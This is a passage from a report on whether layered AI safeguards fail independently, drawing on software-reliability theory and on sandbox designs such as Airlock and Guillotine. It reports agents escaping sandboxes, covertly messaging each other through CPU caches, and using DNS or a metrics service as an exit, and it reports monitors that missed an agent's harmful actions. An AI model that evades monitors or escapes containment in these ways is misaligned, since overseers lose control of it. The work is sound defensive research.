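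In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued mainly that counting identical faults does not measure independence, because different faults in different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not reported how often its programs failed together. Researchers in a later NASA experiment measured this with 20 programs and 921,000 tests, and they also rejected independence. The NASA group included John Kelly, one of the critics.

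Knight and Leveson have much the stronger argument on the narrow question of independence. Their critics' complaint about scale was fairer, since their programs were only a few hundred lines long, but the UCLA programs were small too. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they tested and never claimed that diversity was useless.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Separate teams can make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) turned this idea into a formula. It defines the difficulty of input x, written θ(x), as the fraction of all the programs competent people might write for a given task that fail on x.

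If someone picks a program and an input at random, the chance of failure is the average difficulty, E[θ]. Now pick two programs separately. On any particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and because the teams did not communicate, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the probability of joint failure under the product rule. The second is the variance of difficulty, or how much difficulty differs from one input to another. A variance can't be negative, so on average the two programs fail together at least as often as the product rule predicts. The product rule is exact only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

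Suppose that half of all inputs never cause a failure and the other half cause each version to fail 20% of the time. Each version then fails on 10% of inputs overall, so the product rule gives a 1% chance that two versions both fail. But both can fail only on the hard half, where they do so 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. That is 2% of all inputs, twice what the product rule gives. The extra percentage point is the variance in difficulty, because every input's difficulty is 0.1 away from the average and 0.1² = 0.01.

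The teams in this example worked separately, and on any given input, one version's failure doesn't change the chance that the other fails. But when the kind of input is unknown, the first version's failure shows that the input is hard, so the chance that the second version also fails rises from 10% to 20%.

Low failure rates do not remove the problem. If only 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on 0.2% of inputs. The product rule then predicts a joint failure on 4 inputs in a million, but the true figure is 400 in a million. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of two very accurate filters could therefore underestimate joint failures by a much larger factor than one who does the same with two mediocre filters.

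More versions still help, but less than the product rule implies. In the example where half the inputs are hard, each additional version cuts the chance that all fail by a factor of 5 instead of 10. Extra versions don't help with any inputs that would defeat every version anyone would write. In a hypothetical case that Eckhardt and Lee worked through, the product rule implied that five versions and a majority vote would meet a very strict target, but 17 versions were needed when difficulty varied between inputs.

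An attacker can make joint failures more common by sending only hard inputs. In the first example, such an attacker gets past both versions 4% of the time, four times the product rule's figure, without finding any flaw the developer's tests missed.

### Choosing different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams draw on the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if a manager makes the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input that is hard with method A may be easy with method B, so each method has its own difficulty function, and

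P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance of the two difficulties, which is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose method A fails on 15% of one half of the inputs and 5% of the other half, and method B does the reverse. Each fails on 10% overall. If their failures are independent within each half, both fail on 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.75% of inputs, compared with 1% if they were independent overall. If each method failed only on inputs that the other always handles correctly, they would never fail together.

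Showing that a real system has this property is much harder. Littlewood and colleagues could see no way to justify assuming it in a real application. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation for Knight and Leveson's programs. They found a negative correlation in a second set of data, from an experiment in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but the review calls that case rather contrived.

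Deliberately building two versions differently is still worthwhile when the correlation is positive, because the pair usually does better than two versions built the same way if the individual versions are equally reliable. Littlewood and Miller also proved that when any one version is enough to prevent a failure, it is best, other things being equal, to spread the versions evenly over the available methods. A company with five filters and three ways to build them should split them two, two and one instead of three, one and one. This result does not carry over to majority voting, where a harness blocks a reply only if two of three filters flag it, and filters built by three different methods can do worse than three built by the same method.

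The proviso about equal reliability matters because replacing a good filter with a weak one for the sake of diversity can easily let more attacks through. Adding the weak filter alongside the good one cannot let more attacks through if either can block a reply on its own, but it will probably cause more false alarms.

Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether diverse software is worth the effort. Airbus used it for flight control on the A320. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that protects against mistakes in the requirements. AI developers face a similar choice. The incidents at Irregular, where developer and tester misunderstood each other about the network connection, make it hard to recommend restricting communication among the people who build safeguards.

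### Different operating systems

Security engineers similarly hope that an attacker who can break into one operating system will need a new exploit for another. This matters most for intrusion-tolerant systems, which run several copies of a service so that the service still gives correct answers when an attacker controls some of them. If all the copies run on the same operating system, one exploit may be enough to take them all over.

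Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, examined whether different operating systems share vulnerabilities. They used 18 years of data from the US national database of software vulnerabilities, covering 11 operating systems (55 possible pairs). Several combinations had few vulnerabilities in common. They concluded that choosing operating systems carefully could prevent or greatly reduce shared vulnerabilities, but cautioned that the database could not support definitive conclusions.

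This result is more encouraging than Knight and Leveson's, but Garcia and colleagues counted vulnerabilities that people had found and reported, whereas Knight and Leveson ran every program on every input. A flaw that nobody has reported is missing from the count, even if it affects both systems. We also can't infer from a low count how much work an attacker who has broken into one system would need to do to break into the other.

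For the company with the bug-fixing agent, the finding is a reason to consider running the outside firewall on a different operating system from the agent's worker. This would help only with flaws in the operating system. If both machines run the same monitoring program, a bug in it may affect both, and a stolen administrator password would work on both if both accept it. The company would also have to keep two operating systems up to date, and staff who know one well may configure the other badly.

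### When a monitor resembles the agent

Independence is harder to judge for filters and monitors that rely on language models than for operating systems, because nobody wrote the models' rules line by line or can inspect them for a common fault. Running the same model twice is the least diverse arrangement. When Shorthill and colleagues adapted a hardware checklist to software, they allowed for this sort of duplication by raising the maximum share of failures with a common cause from 0.3 to 0.999.

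Two different models are better than one model used twice, but their failures may still be far from independent. In Yang's test of action reviewers, two judges missed the same actions almost five times as often as they would have if they failed independently. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, variation in how hard the actions are to judge would explain all of this excess, but Yang could attribute only part of the link between the judges to difficulty. Similar training data might explain some of the rest, though the test did not establish this.

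In the same test, a set of fixed rules and one of those judges failed almost independently. This fits Littlewood and Miller's argument, because matching text patterns and asking a model for an opinion are very different methods. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend a similar arrangement on broader grounds. They suggest guarding AI components with a series of simpler systems, ending in conventional software that engineers can understand well enough to vouch for.

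A monitor that resembles the agent it watches can also miss that agent's harmful actions even if it does well on ordinary tests. Suppose a model recognises 90% of harmful actions and avoids those when it works as an agent. The harmful actions it still takes are all from the 10% it fails to recognise. If a second copy of the model acted as the monitor and judged every action in exactly the same way, it would approve all of these harmful actions, even though it would catch 90% of those in a test set written by people.

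Real models are less consistent than that, but something similar happened when Anthropic's new monitors accepted the Mythos 5 agent's mistaken reasoning. A monitor from another company might not have done better, since Järviniemi and colleagues found that other companies' models behaved similarly in the same kind of situation.

Mythos 5 often recognised the harm in an attack when researchers asked about it directly. So a copy of the agent's model may catch a harmful action if it is asked a different question, or if it sees the action without the agent's justification.

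Older software provides some support for this idea. Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. Records cited by Littlewood and colleagues show that the slight differences between the copies' states were enough for the system to tolerate 82% of software failures. The approach is less dependable against any particular fault. When Knight and Ammann gave programs from the 1986 experiment a slightly altered version of an input that had made them fail, the chance of another failure ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the fault.

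Hiding the agent's reasoning from every monitor would be a mistake, because the reasoning was the clearest warning sign in OpenAI's incident. A developer could run one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that receives only the actions and their targets, and investigate whenever their results differ.

### Seven alignment techniques compared

The methods that make a model behave well in the first place may also fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven of them:

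- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kinds they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
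- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the combined result.

Dung and Mai assessed each technique against seven conditions in which it might fail.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | 2 of 7 | Debate |
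| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 of 7 | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | 4 of 7 | None |
| AI systems collude | 3 of 7 | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly | 4 of 7 | None |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | 4 of 7 | None |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | 6 of 7 | None |

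The techniques that are easiest to adopt share the most failure conditions. Human feedback is prone to five of the seven, and both AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are prone to the same five, plus collusion. If the assessments are right, adding either one to human feedback removes none of its weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering share only one condition, the last in the table, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

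Dung and Mai based these assessments on their reading of the literature, not on observed failures, and they call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Some entries in their summary table are debatable even by their own account. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but they warn in their discussion that it may be prone to both.

Dung and Mai deliberately looked for general conditions that many techniques might share and left out weaknesses peculiar to one technique, so their choice of conditions made some overlap likely. Techniques that share a condition also may not fail together. For example, two techniques may both be vulnerable to sudden jumps in capability and still fail at different capability levels. The table is useful for deciding which combinations to test first, but nobody should convert it into a probability.

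It also leaves out sandboxes, filters and monitors to keep the analysis focused. Dung and Mai suggest that these are promising additional layers because they are so different. That seems right for a sandbox, which blocks a forbidden connection whether or not the model's training has failed, but less clearly right for a monitor built on a model that went through the same training as the agent.

### Testing the pair

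A developer can avoid much of this theory by testing two filters together and counting the attacks that get past both, but showing that the joint miss rate is low takes many tests. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses requires seeing it work about 4,600 times in a row. For once in 10,000 uses, the number is about 46,000. Yang's test included 560 harmful actions. By the same formula, a developer who ran that many attacks and saw none get past both filters could claim with 99% confidence only that the joint miss rate was below about 0.8%.

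Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that different designs fail independently when the software must be as reliable as aircraft require. AI filters are far less reliable than flight software, so their joint failures are easier to measure. But the measurement holds only for attacks like those in the test, so the developer should include attacks designed to beat both filters and repeat the test when either filter changes.

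### Two different filters on one host

The simplest system that Littlewood and colleagues analyse is a pair of programs that can each shut down an industrial plant. Each program has its own sensors, computer and shutdown equipment, and neither can stop the other from acting. The formulas for diverse versions cover only the programs' own mistakes, not an attacker who takes over a computer running both programs.

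Suppose the bug-fixing company installs two output filters on one worker, and the two never miss the same reply. If attackers take over that worker in 1% of attacks, both filters still fail in at least 1% of attacks.

Moving one filter to another host would help, but the two would still share the harness that sends them replies and acts on their verdicts. If the harness skips the check or ignores a refusal, the filters' design and location make no difference. The filters may also share instructions. Two unrelated models could easily approve the same attack if both are wrongly told that a test network is offline. People at Anthropic and Irregular similarly did not realise that their machines were connected.

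## Placing a safeguard beyond the reach of the system it watches

The remedy for a shared host is to keep at least one safeguard that blocks harm and one that detects it outside the agent's compromise domain, which is everything an attacker could control from the agent's machine. Both are needed because an attacker whom nobody notices can keep looking for a flaw in the barrier, and a monitor without a barrier can only report the harm.

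A developer can map the compromise domain on paper. The developer assumes that the agent fully controls its own machine and lists everything that machine can command. They then add the systems that the passwords and keys stored there would open, along with everything those systems can command, and continue until the list stops growing. For the bug-fixing agent, the list starts with the worker's kernel and the containers on that worker. If one of those containers holds an administrator's password for the cluster, the list also includes every worker, the proxy and the output classifier.

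### What remains shared at each distance

The options below run from weakest to strongest.

| Where the safeguard runs | What it can survive | What it still shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Another process on the same machine | A takeover of the agent's own program | The kernel and everything under it |
| Another virtual machine on the same computer | A takeover of the agent's guest kernel | The hypervisor, the processor, the host's administrators |
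| Another machine in the cluster | A takeover of the agent's whole host | The network, control plane, identity system and software updates |
| Separate hardware on the agent's only route out | A takeover of the control plane, if it has no authority over the device | The site, the power supply and often the administrators |
| Separate hardware with its own administrators and credentials | Theft of an account that manages the agent | Suppliers, the site, and any mistaken belief the two teams have in common |

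A separate process protects a monitor only until the agent takes over the kernel.

Running a monitor in a second virtual machine protects it from a takeover of the agent's guest kernel, but whoever controls the host can usually read or stop both machines. The processor may also leak information between them. In tests that OpenAI described in October 2026, two agents in separate virtual machines on one computer passed messages through the processor's cache, even though they had no network and no files that both could write to, according to *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet APPSO. Most of these tests gave the agents hints about the direction or coding of the messages, so they are weaker evidence of what agents would manage without help.

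Moving the monitor to another machine means it no longer shares a hypervisor or processor with the system it watches. But if both machines belong to the same cluster, the control plane can still delete the monitor, and one bad update can break both machines.

Separate hardware is a stronger safeguard when it does a single job and sits on the agent's only route out. An example is a firewall device with its own processor, memory and software. The control plane can't reconfigure such a device unless somebody has given it permission.

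Separate administrators and credentials improve every other option, and without them even separate hardware may add little. The firewall's accounts should use a different login system from the cluster's, so that one stolen signing key can't give an attacker access to both.

### Airlock: two virtual machines and a remote log

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, November 2026) describes a design meant to provide much of this separation on a single computer. It uses confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the host's operating system and hypervisor. Putting an agent and its supervisor in one such machine would protect both from the host, but an agent that took over the machine's kernel would also control the supervisor. The design therefore uses two virtual machines. One runs the agent and its tools, and the other, called the Airlock machine, holds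 the rules, the passwords and the record-keeping software.

The system works as follows:

1. The user gives the Airlock machine a list of permitted network destinations, a list of permitted files and any passwords that the agent's task requires.
2. Trusted firmware, the low-level software built into the computer, checks a fingerprint of each machine's starting software. It sets aside memory that only these two machines can use, and stops the agent's machine from sharing any memory with the host. Neither the agent nor the host can change this arrangement afterwards.
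3. The agent starts in a container inside its own machine. That machine has no network card or disk it can use independently, so the agent has to send its requests to the Airlock machine.
4. When the agent wants a connection, the Airlock machine checks the destination and, if the rules allow it, opens the connection itself. The agent has only dummy passwords. The Airlock machine substitutes the real ones in requests to approved destinations.
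5. When any program on the agent's machine asks for a file, the Airlock machine checks the file rules first. A compromised kernel has to go through the same check.
6. The Airlock machine records the requests and sends the records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service on other computers that accepts new entries but never changes or deletes old ones.

The records form a chain. Each contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the record before it, so altering one record breaks its link with the next. An attacker who controlled the whole log could recompute every fingerprint and hide the change, so the Airlock machine keeps sending the fingerprints to the outside ledger. A new encrypted web connection doesn't open until the ledger has accepted its record. File accesses go ahead immediately, and the machine sends their records afterward, every two seconds by default. When nothing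 happens, the system still sends a record every ten seconds, so an auditor can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

| What the attacker controls | Network and file rules | Real passwords | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's machine, including its kernel | Still apply | Out of the agent's direct reach, though approved requests still use them | Remain intact and continue |
| The host | Still apply to requests through the Airlock machine | Remain protected | Remain intact, though the host can halt the machine that writes them |
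| The Airlock machine | Lost | Lost | Those already in the ledger survive |

If an attacker takes over the Airlock machine, an investigator may lose the last few seconds of records of file accesses, name lookups and unencrypted web requests. Records written after the takeover are not reliable evidence, because the attacker controls the software that writes them.

An agent that has also taken over the host is harder to contain. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the agent and the host could exchange data through their few remaining points of contact, or through the timing of their activity. If the host has its own network connection, the agent might get data out without passing through the Airlock machine, though it still would not have the passwords. A firewall outside the computer would therefore be useful.

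The trusted computing base is also larger than the phrase "hardware-isolated" might suggest. It includes the processor, its firmware and everything in the Airlock machine, including a full Linux kernel that, as on any Linux host, is too large to meet Anderson's standard. In the prototype, both machines run the same version of Linux, so a flaw in it could affect both. But the agent can send the Airlock machine only network and file requests, which leaves far fewer places to attack than an ordinary shared kernel. The ledger's operator also has to be trustworthy, and the user has to write sensible rules. Airlock cannot prevent an agent from misusing a service that the rules permit.

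Airlock added a modest delay, raising the average time on 12 tasks, each run six times, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Adding the remote log raised it to 95.0 seconds, about 11% above the time without Airlock. Most of the log's delay comes from waiting about a quarter of a second for each new encrypted connection. Waiting for the AI model took up more than 70% of the time with or without Airlock, so the overall averages hide much of the slowdown elsewhere. The agent's local work took 33% longer, and the channel between the two machines carried 51–70% less data per second than a channel within one machine.

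These figures are approximate because no commercial processor had the Arm feature that Airlock needs at the time. Abdollahi and colleagues used a development board that imitates the feature in software, and they expect lower overhead on real hardware. They measured speed and checked that the system worked, but they argued for its security only from its design. A test against an AI model skilled at hacking would be more convincing.

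Another suggestion is to move the supervisor's work to a data processing unit, a network card with its own processor. Nvidia is promoting such a design, called Sentry. It would put the rules, passwords and logging on separate hardware, but the safeguard would work only if the agent had no way around the card.

### Guillotine: separate processor cores

Airlock confines the machine where an agent's commands run, but the model itself may run elsewhere. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes confining the model, using a chip with one set of processor cores for the model and another for the software that supervises it. Each set would have its own caches and memory, and no wiring would run from the model's cores to the supervisor's memory.

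A supervising core could pause a model core, inspect or change its contents, or turn it off. To use any device, including a graphics processor, the model would have to write a request in a small shared area of memory, and a supervising core would decide whether to carry it out. The supervising software would be simple enough for its developers to prove mathematically that it lacks certain kinds of bug. If it failed one of its own checks, it would restart with the model offline.

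The design has six levels of isolation. At "probation", the system restricts the model's inputs and outputs or records more of them. At "severed", the model can't communicate at all, but staff can still examine its memory. As a last resort, staff could disconnect the network cables or flood the data centre. Important decisions would require a vote among several administrators, so stealing one administrator's account would not be enough to control them.

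Guillotine prevents leaks through the caches that a model and its supervisor would otherwise share by removing those caches, whereas Airlock only reduces such leaks. But Guillotine needs new chips, and Mickens and colleagues also want laws that require dangerous models to run on them. A developer could try Airlock's approach much sooner. Guillotine's trusted computing base includes the detector that decides whether a model is misbehaving. If the detector misses the misbehaviour, nobody will know to disconnect the cables.

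### OpenAI's rebuilt research environment

OpenAI began rebuilding its research environment after agents got out of it in July 2026. Its plan assumes that an attacker may take over a workload, a supporting service or an entire computer. High-risk code must run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, the sandbox's and the wider cluster's. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a compromised workload or service from changing its own network limits. High-risk work is not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that this work can still contact.

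The first round of improvements did not prevent another escape. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) recounts that in September an agent used the name-lookup system to reach a chatbot on the internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again to improve its security.

In October, OpenAI announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). They instead practise browsing on a stored, indexed collection of web pages, which removes one of the main reasons for making exceptions to the network rules.

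The environment now has several nested boundaries. A restricted container runs in a small virtual machine. Outside the physical server, firewalls limit connections, and permissions restrict which cloud services the server can use. APPSO explains that these outer limits should hold even if an agent controls the server.

OpenAI tested the outer limits by giving agents full control of the host in a copy of the environment, along with source code, configuration files and documents about known flaws. OpenAI assumed that the agents had already evaded the monitors. In one run, an agent used a permitted connection to make a service that collects performance measurements contact outside addresses. The package service had provided the same kind of exit in July.

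The firewall allowed the connection because OpenAI still needs some outside links for measurements, logs and identity checks. So an agent can get out through the same links that help staff watch and manage the system. A developer could reduce this risk by sending logs through hardware that passes data in only one direction, but identity checks need a reply and would have to use another route.

OpenAI reports that it fixed the problems and added monitoring. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the tests' findings. Starting outside the sandbox was a good method, because a test that began inside might never have reached the flaw in the outer limits. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was presenting sandboxing as one part of a defence that also includes alignment tests and close monitoring of models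 in internal use.

### Independence rules for nuclear and chemical plants

Other industries already have rules about separation. The IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants: Design* (SSR-2/1) requires the levels of defence in depth to be independent as far as practicable, so that the failure of one does not weaken the others. It also requires designers to prevent interference between a plant's control systems, which run it, and its protection systems, which shut it down in an emergency. If both use the same signal, the equipment that supplies it counts as part of the protection system.

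The rule about signals would suit AI monitors, because a monitor may read results that the harness supplies. Under a similar rule, a developer would have to secure that part of the harness as carefully as the monitor, or give the monitor its own source of data. Either measure would make falsified transcripts like those at OpenAI harder to produce.

IEC 61511, an international standard for process plants such as refineries, makes a similar distinction. An ordinary control system keeps pressure and temperature within their normal range, and a safety system shuts equipment down if they go too high. The control system must be separate enough not to compromise the safety system, unless the company builds the control system to the same safety standard. Engineers must also assess whether one cause could defeat several layers of protection. They may claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for a layer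 in the ordinary control system. A comparable limit for AI would prevent a developer from claiming a thousandfold reduction for checks that run inside the harness.

The comparison has limits. Plant engineers can study known hazards and decades of equipment failures, while a capable agent may look for weaknesses the designers missed. "As far as practicable" is also open to interpretation. Experienced regulators settle disputes over it for reactors, but no regulator has comparable experience with AI sandboxes. AI developers do have an easier job after shutdown, because a reactor still needs cooling for a long time, while a stopped agent usually needs nothing.

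### How to test whether safeguards are independent

To find out whether a safeguard is independent, a developer has to make something else fail and watch what happens. Staff first trace dependencies by listing what each safeguard needs to run, receive data, act and accept instructions. The list should include easily forgotten items such as name lookup, the clock, software updates and the person who answers the alarm. Any item that appears under two safeguards is a shared component.

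Staff then use a copy of the system to run the two tests that the three-premise argument requires on each shared component. One is an outage, and the other is a takeover in which a tester plays the attacker. During each test, a harmless program tries things the rules forbid, such as connecting to a blocked address that the company owns. Staff record which safeguards block the attempt, whether an alarm reaches a person, and how long it takes to stop the program.

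Organising the drills around shared components saves a lot of work. Seven safeguards can fail together in 120 combinations of two or more, which is too many to test one by one. If they have six shared components, twelve drills cover an outage and a takeover of each.

These drills can prove that two safeguards are dependent, but not that they are independent, because they cover only the components someone has listed. The results also go out of date when engineers change the system. OpenAI is investing in automated tests in which its own models continually try to cross the boundaries. This should catch new gaps sooner, though a model may miss a flaw that a different model or a person would find.

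### Separation in the example deployment

Suppose the company moves the bug-fixing agent into a microVM on a small cluster used only for agents, and puts a firewall device on the cluster's only route out. The device has its own short list of approved destinations, and a separate team manages it through a separate login system. Beyond the firewall, a network sensor alerts staff to traffic bound for any address not on that list. The same team manages the sensor, which sends alerts over its own line.

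An attacker who took over the control plane could previously send data out without triggering an alarm. The attacker would now also have to defeat the firewall and the network sensor.

The firewall has to let the agent contact the package mirror, so if the mirror could also reach the internet, it might become an exit like OpenAI's package service. The company can avoid this by having another machine download approved packages and copy them to the mirror, which then needs no internet access. The agent needs to reach only a few fixed addresses, so the company can also block outside name lookups.

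The table lists the results that the company should expect from its takeover drills.

| Component the tester controls | What should still block traffic | What should still raise an alarm | What staff can still use to cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's guest kernel | Proxy and firewall | Network sensor | Control plane or firewall |
| Worker's kernel | Firewall | Network sensor | Firewall |
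| Control plane | Firewall | Network sensor | Firewall |
| Package mirror | Firewall | Network sensor | Control plane or firewall |
| Company's main login system | Firewall | Network sensor | Firewall |
| Firewall | Proxy | Host sensor and network sensor | Control plane |

An empty cell after the real drill would mean that losing one component is enough to lose prevention, detection or response. The firewall and the network sensor appear in nearly every row of the table and have the same administrators, so one dishonest or careless administrator could undermine both. Requiring a second person to approve changes would help. None of these measures prevents the agent from putting harmful code in the repository, which it has permission to change, so the company still needs people or tools to review that code.

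### Objections to separation

Cost is the most obvious objection. In Airlock's tests, the supervisor's machine took one of the three processor cores and a third of the memory, which would be expensive across thousands of agents. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards and models, and reported significant costs and delays. But much of this came from rebuilding after an incident, and separation should be cheaper when a developer plans for it from the start. It makes sense to reserve the strictest arrangements for dangerous work such as hacking tests. An agent with weak hacking skills and no valuable passwords may need only a virtual machine and an outside firewall.

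A more serious objection is that the supervisor becomes a new shared component. Airlock puts the network rules, file rules and passwords on one machine, so an attacker who takes over that machine gets all three. Even so, an agent would usually have to compromise its own machine and then find another flaw to reach the supervisor, whereas under the older arrangement the first step could be enough. This benefit disappears if the attacker can reach the supervisor directly, for instance by stealing its administrator's password.

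The number of agents that depend on one supervisor also matters. Airlock gives each agent its own supervisor, so taking over one does not automatically expose the rest. A single supervisor for a thousand agents would be cheaper, but it could become another meeting place like OpenAI's package service. Copies of the same supervisor still share any defect in its code, so they need to be updated promptly.

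Extra safeguards also give engineers more to misconfigure. Airlock adds about 12,600 lines of code, and any new firewall rule could contain a mistake. This is a good reason to keep the outermost barrier simple. A device that permits a few addresses and blocks everything else is much easier to check than a program designed to judge an agent's intentions. If the company can afford only one new safeguard, such a device is probably the best choice.

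The hardest problem is that staff may not act on an alarm, even if separation ensures that it arrives. OpenAI had accurate warnings weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that in the September escape, monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

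Response therefore needs the same separation as prevention and detection. OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test if the people on call don't answer quickly. A developer could go further and have the outside firewall cut the agent's connections whenever a serious alert goes unanswered for a few minutes. False alarms would interrupt legitimate work, but staff could restore the connections after checking the alert. The developer should also test the shutdown by continuing each drill until the agent has stopped.
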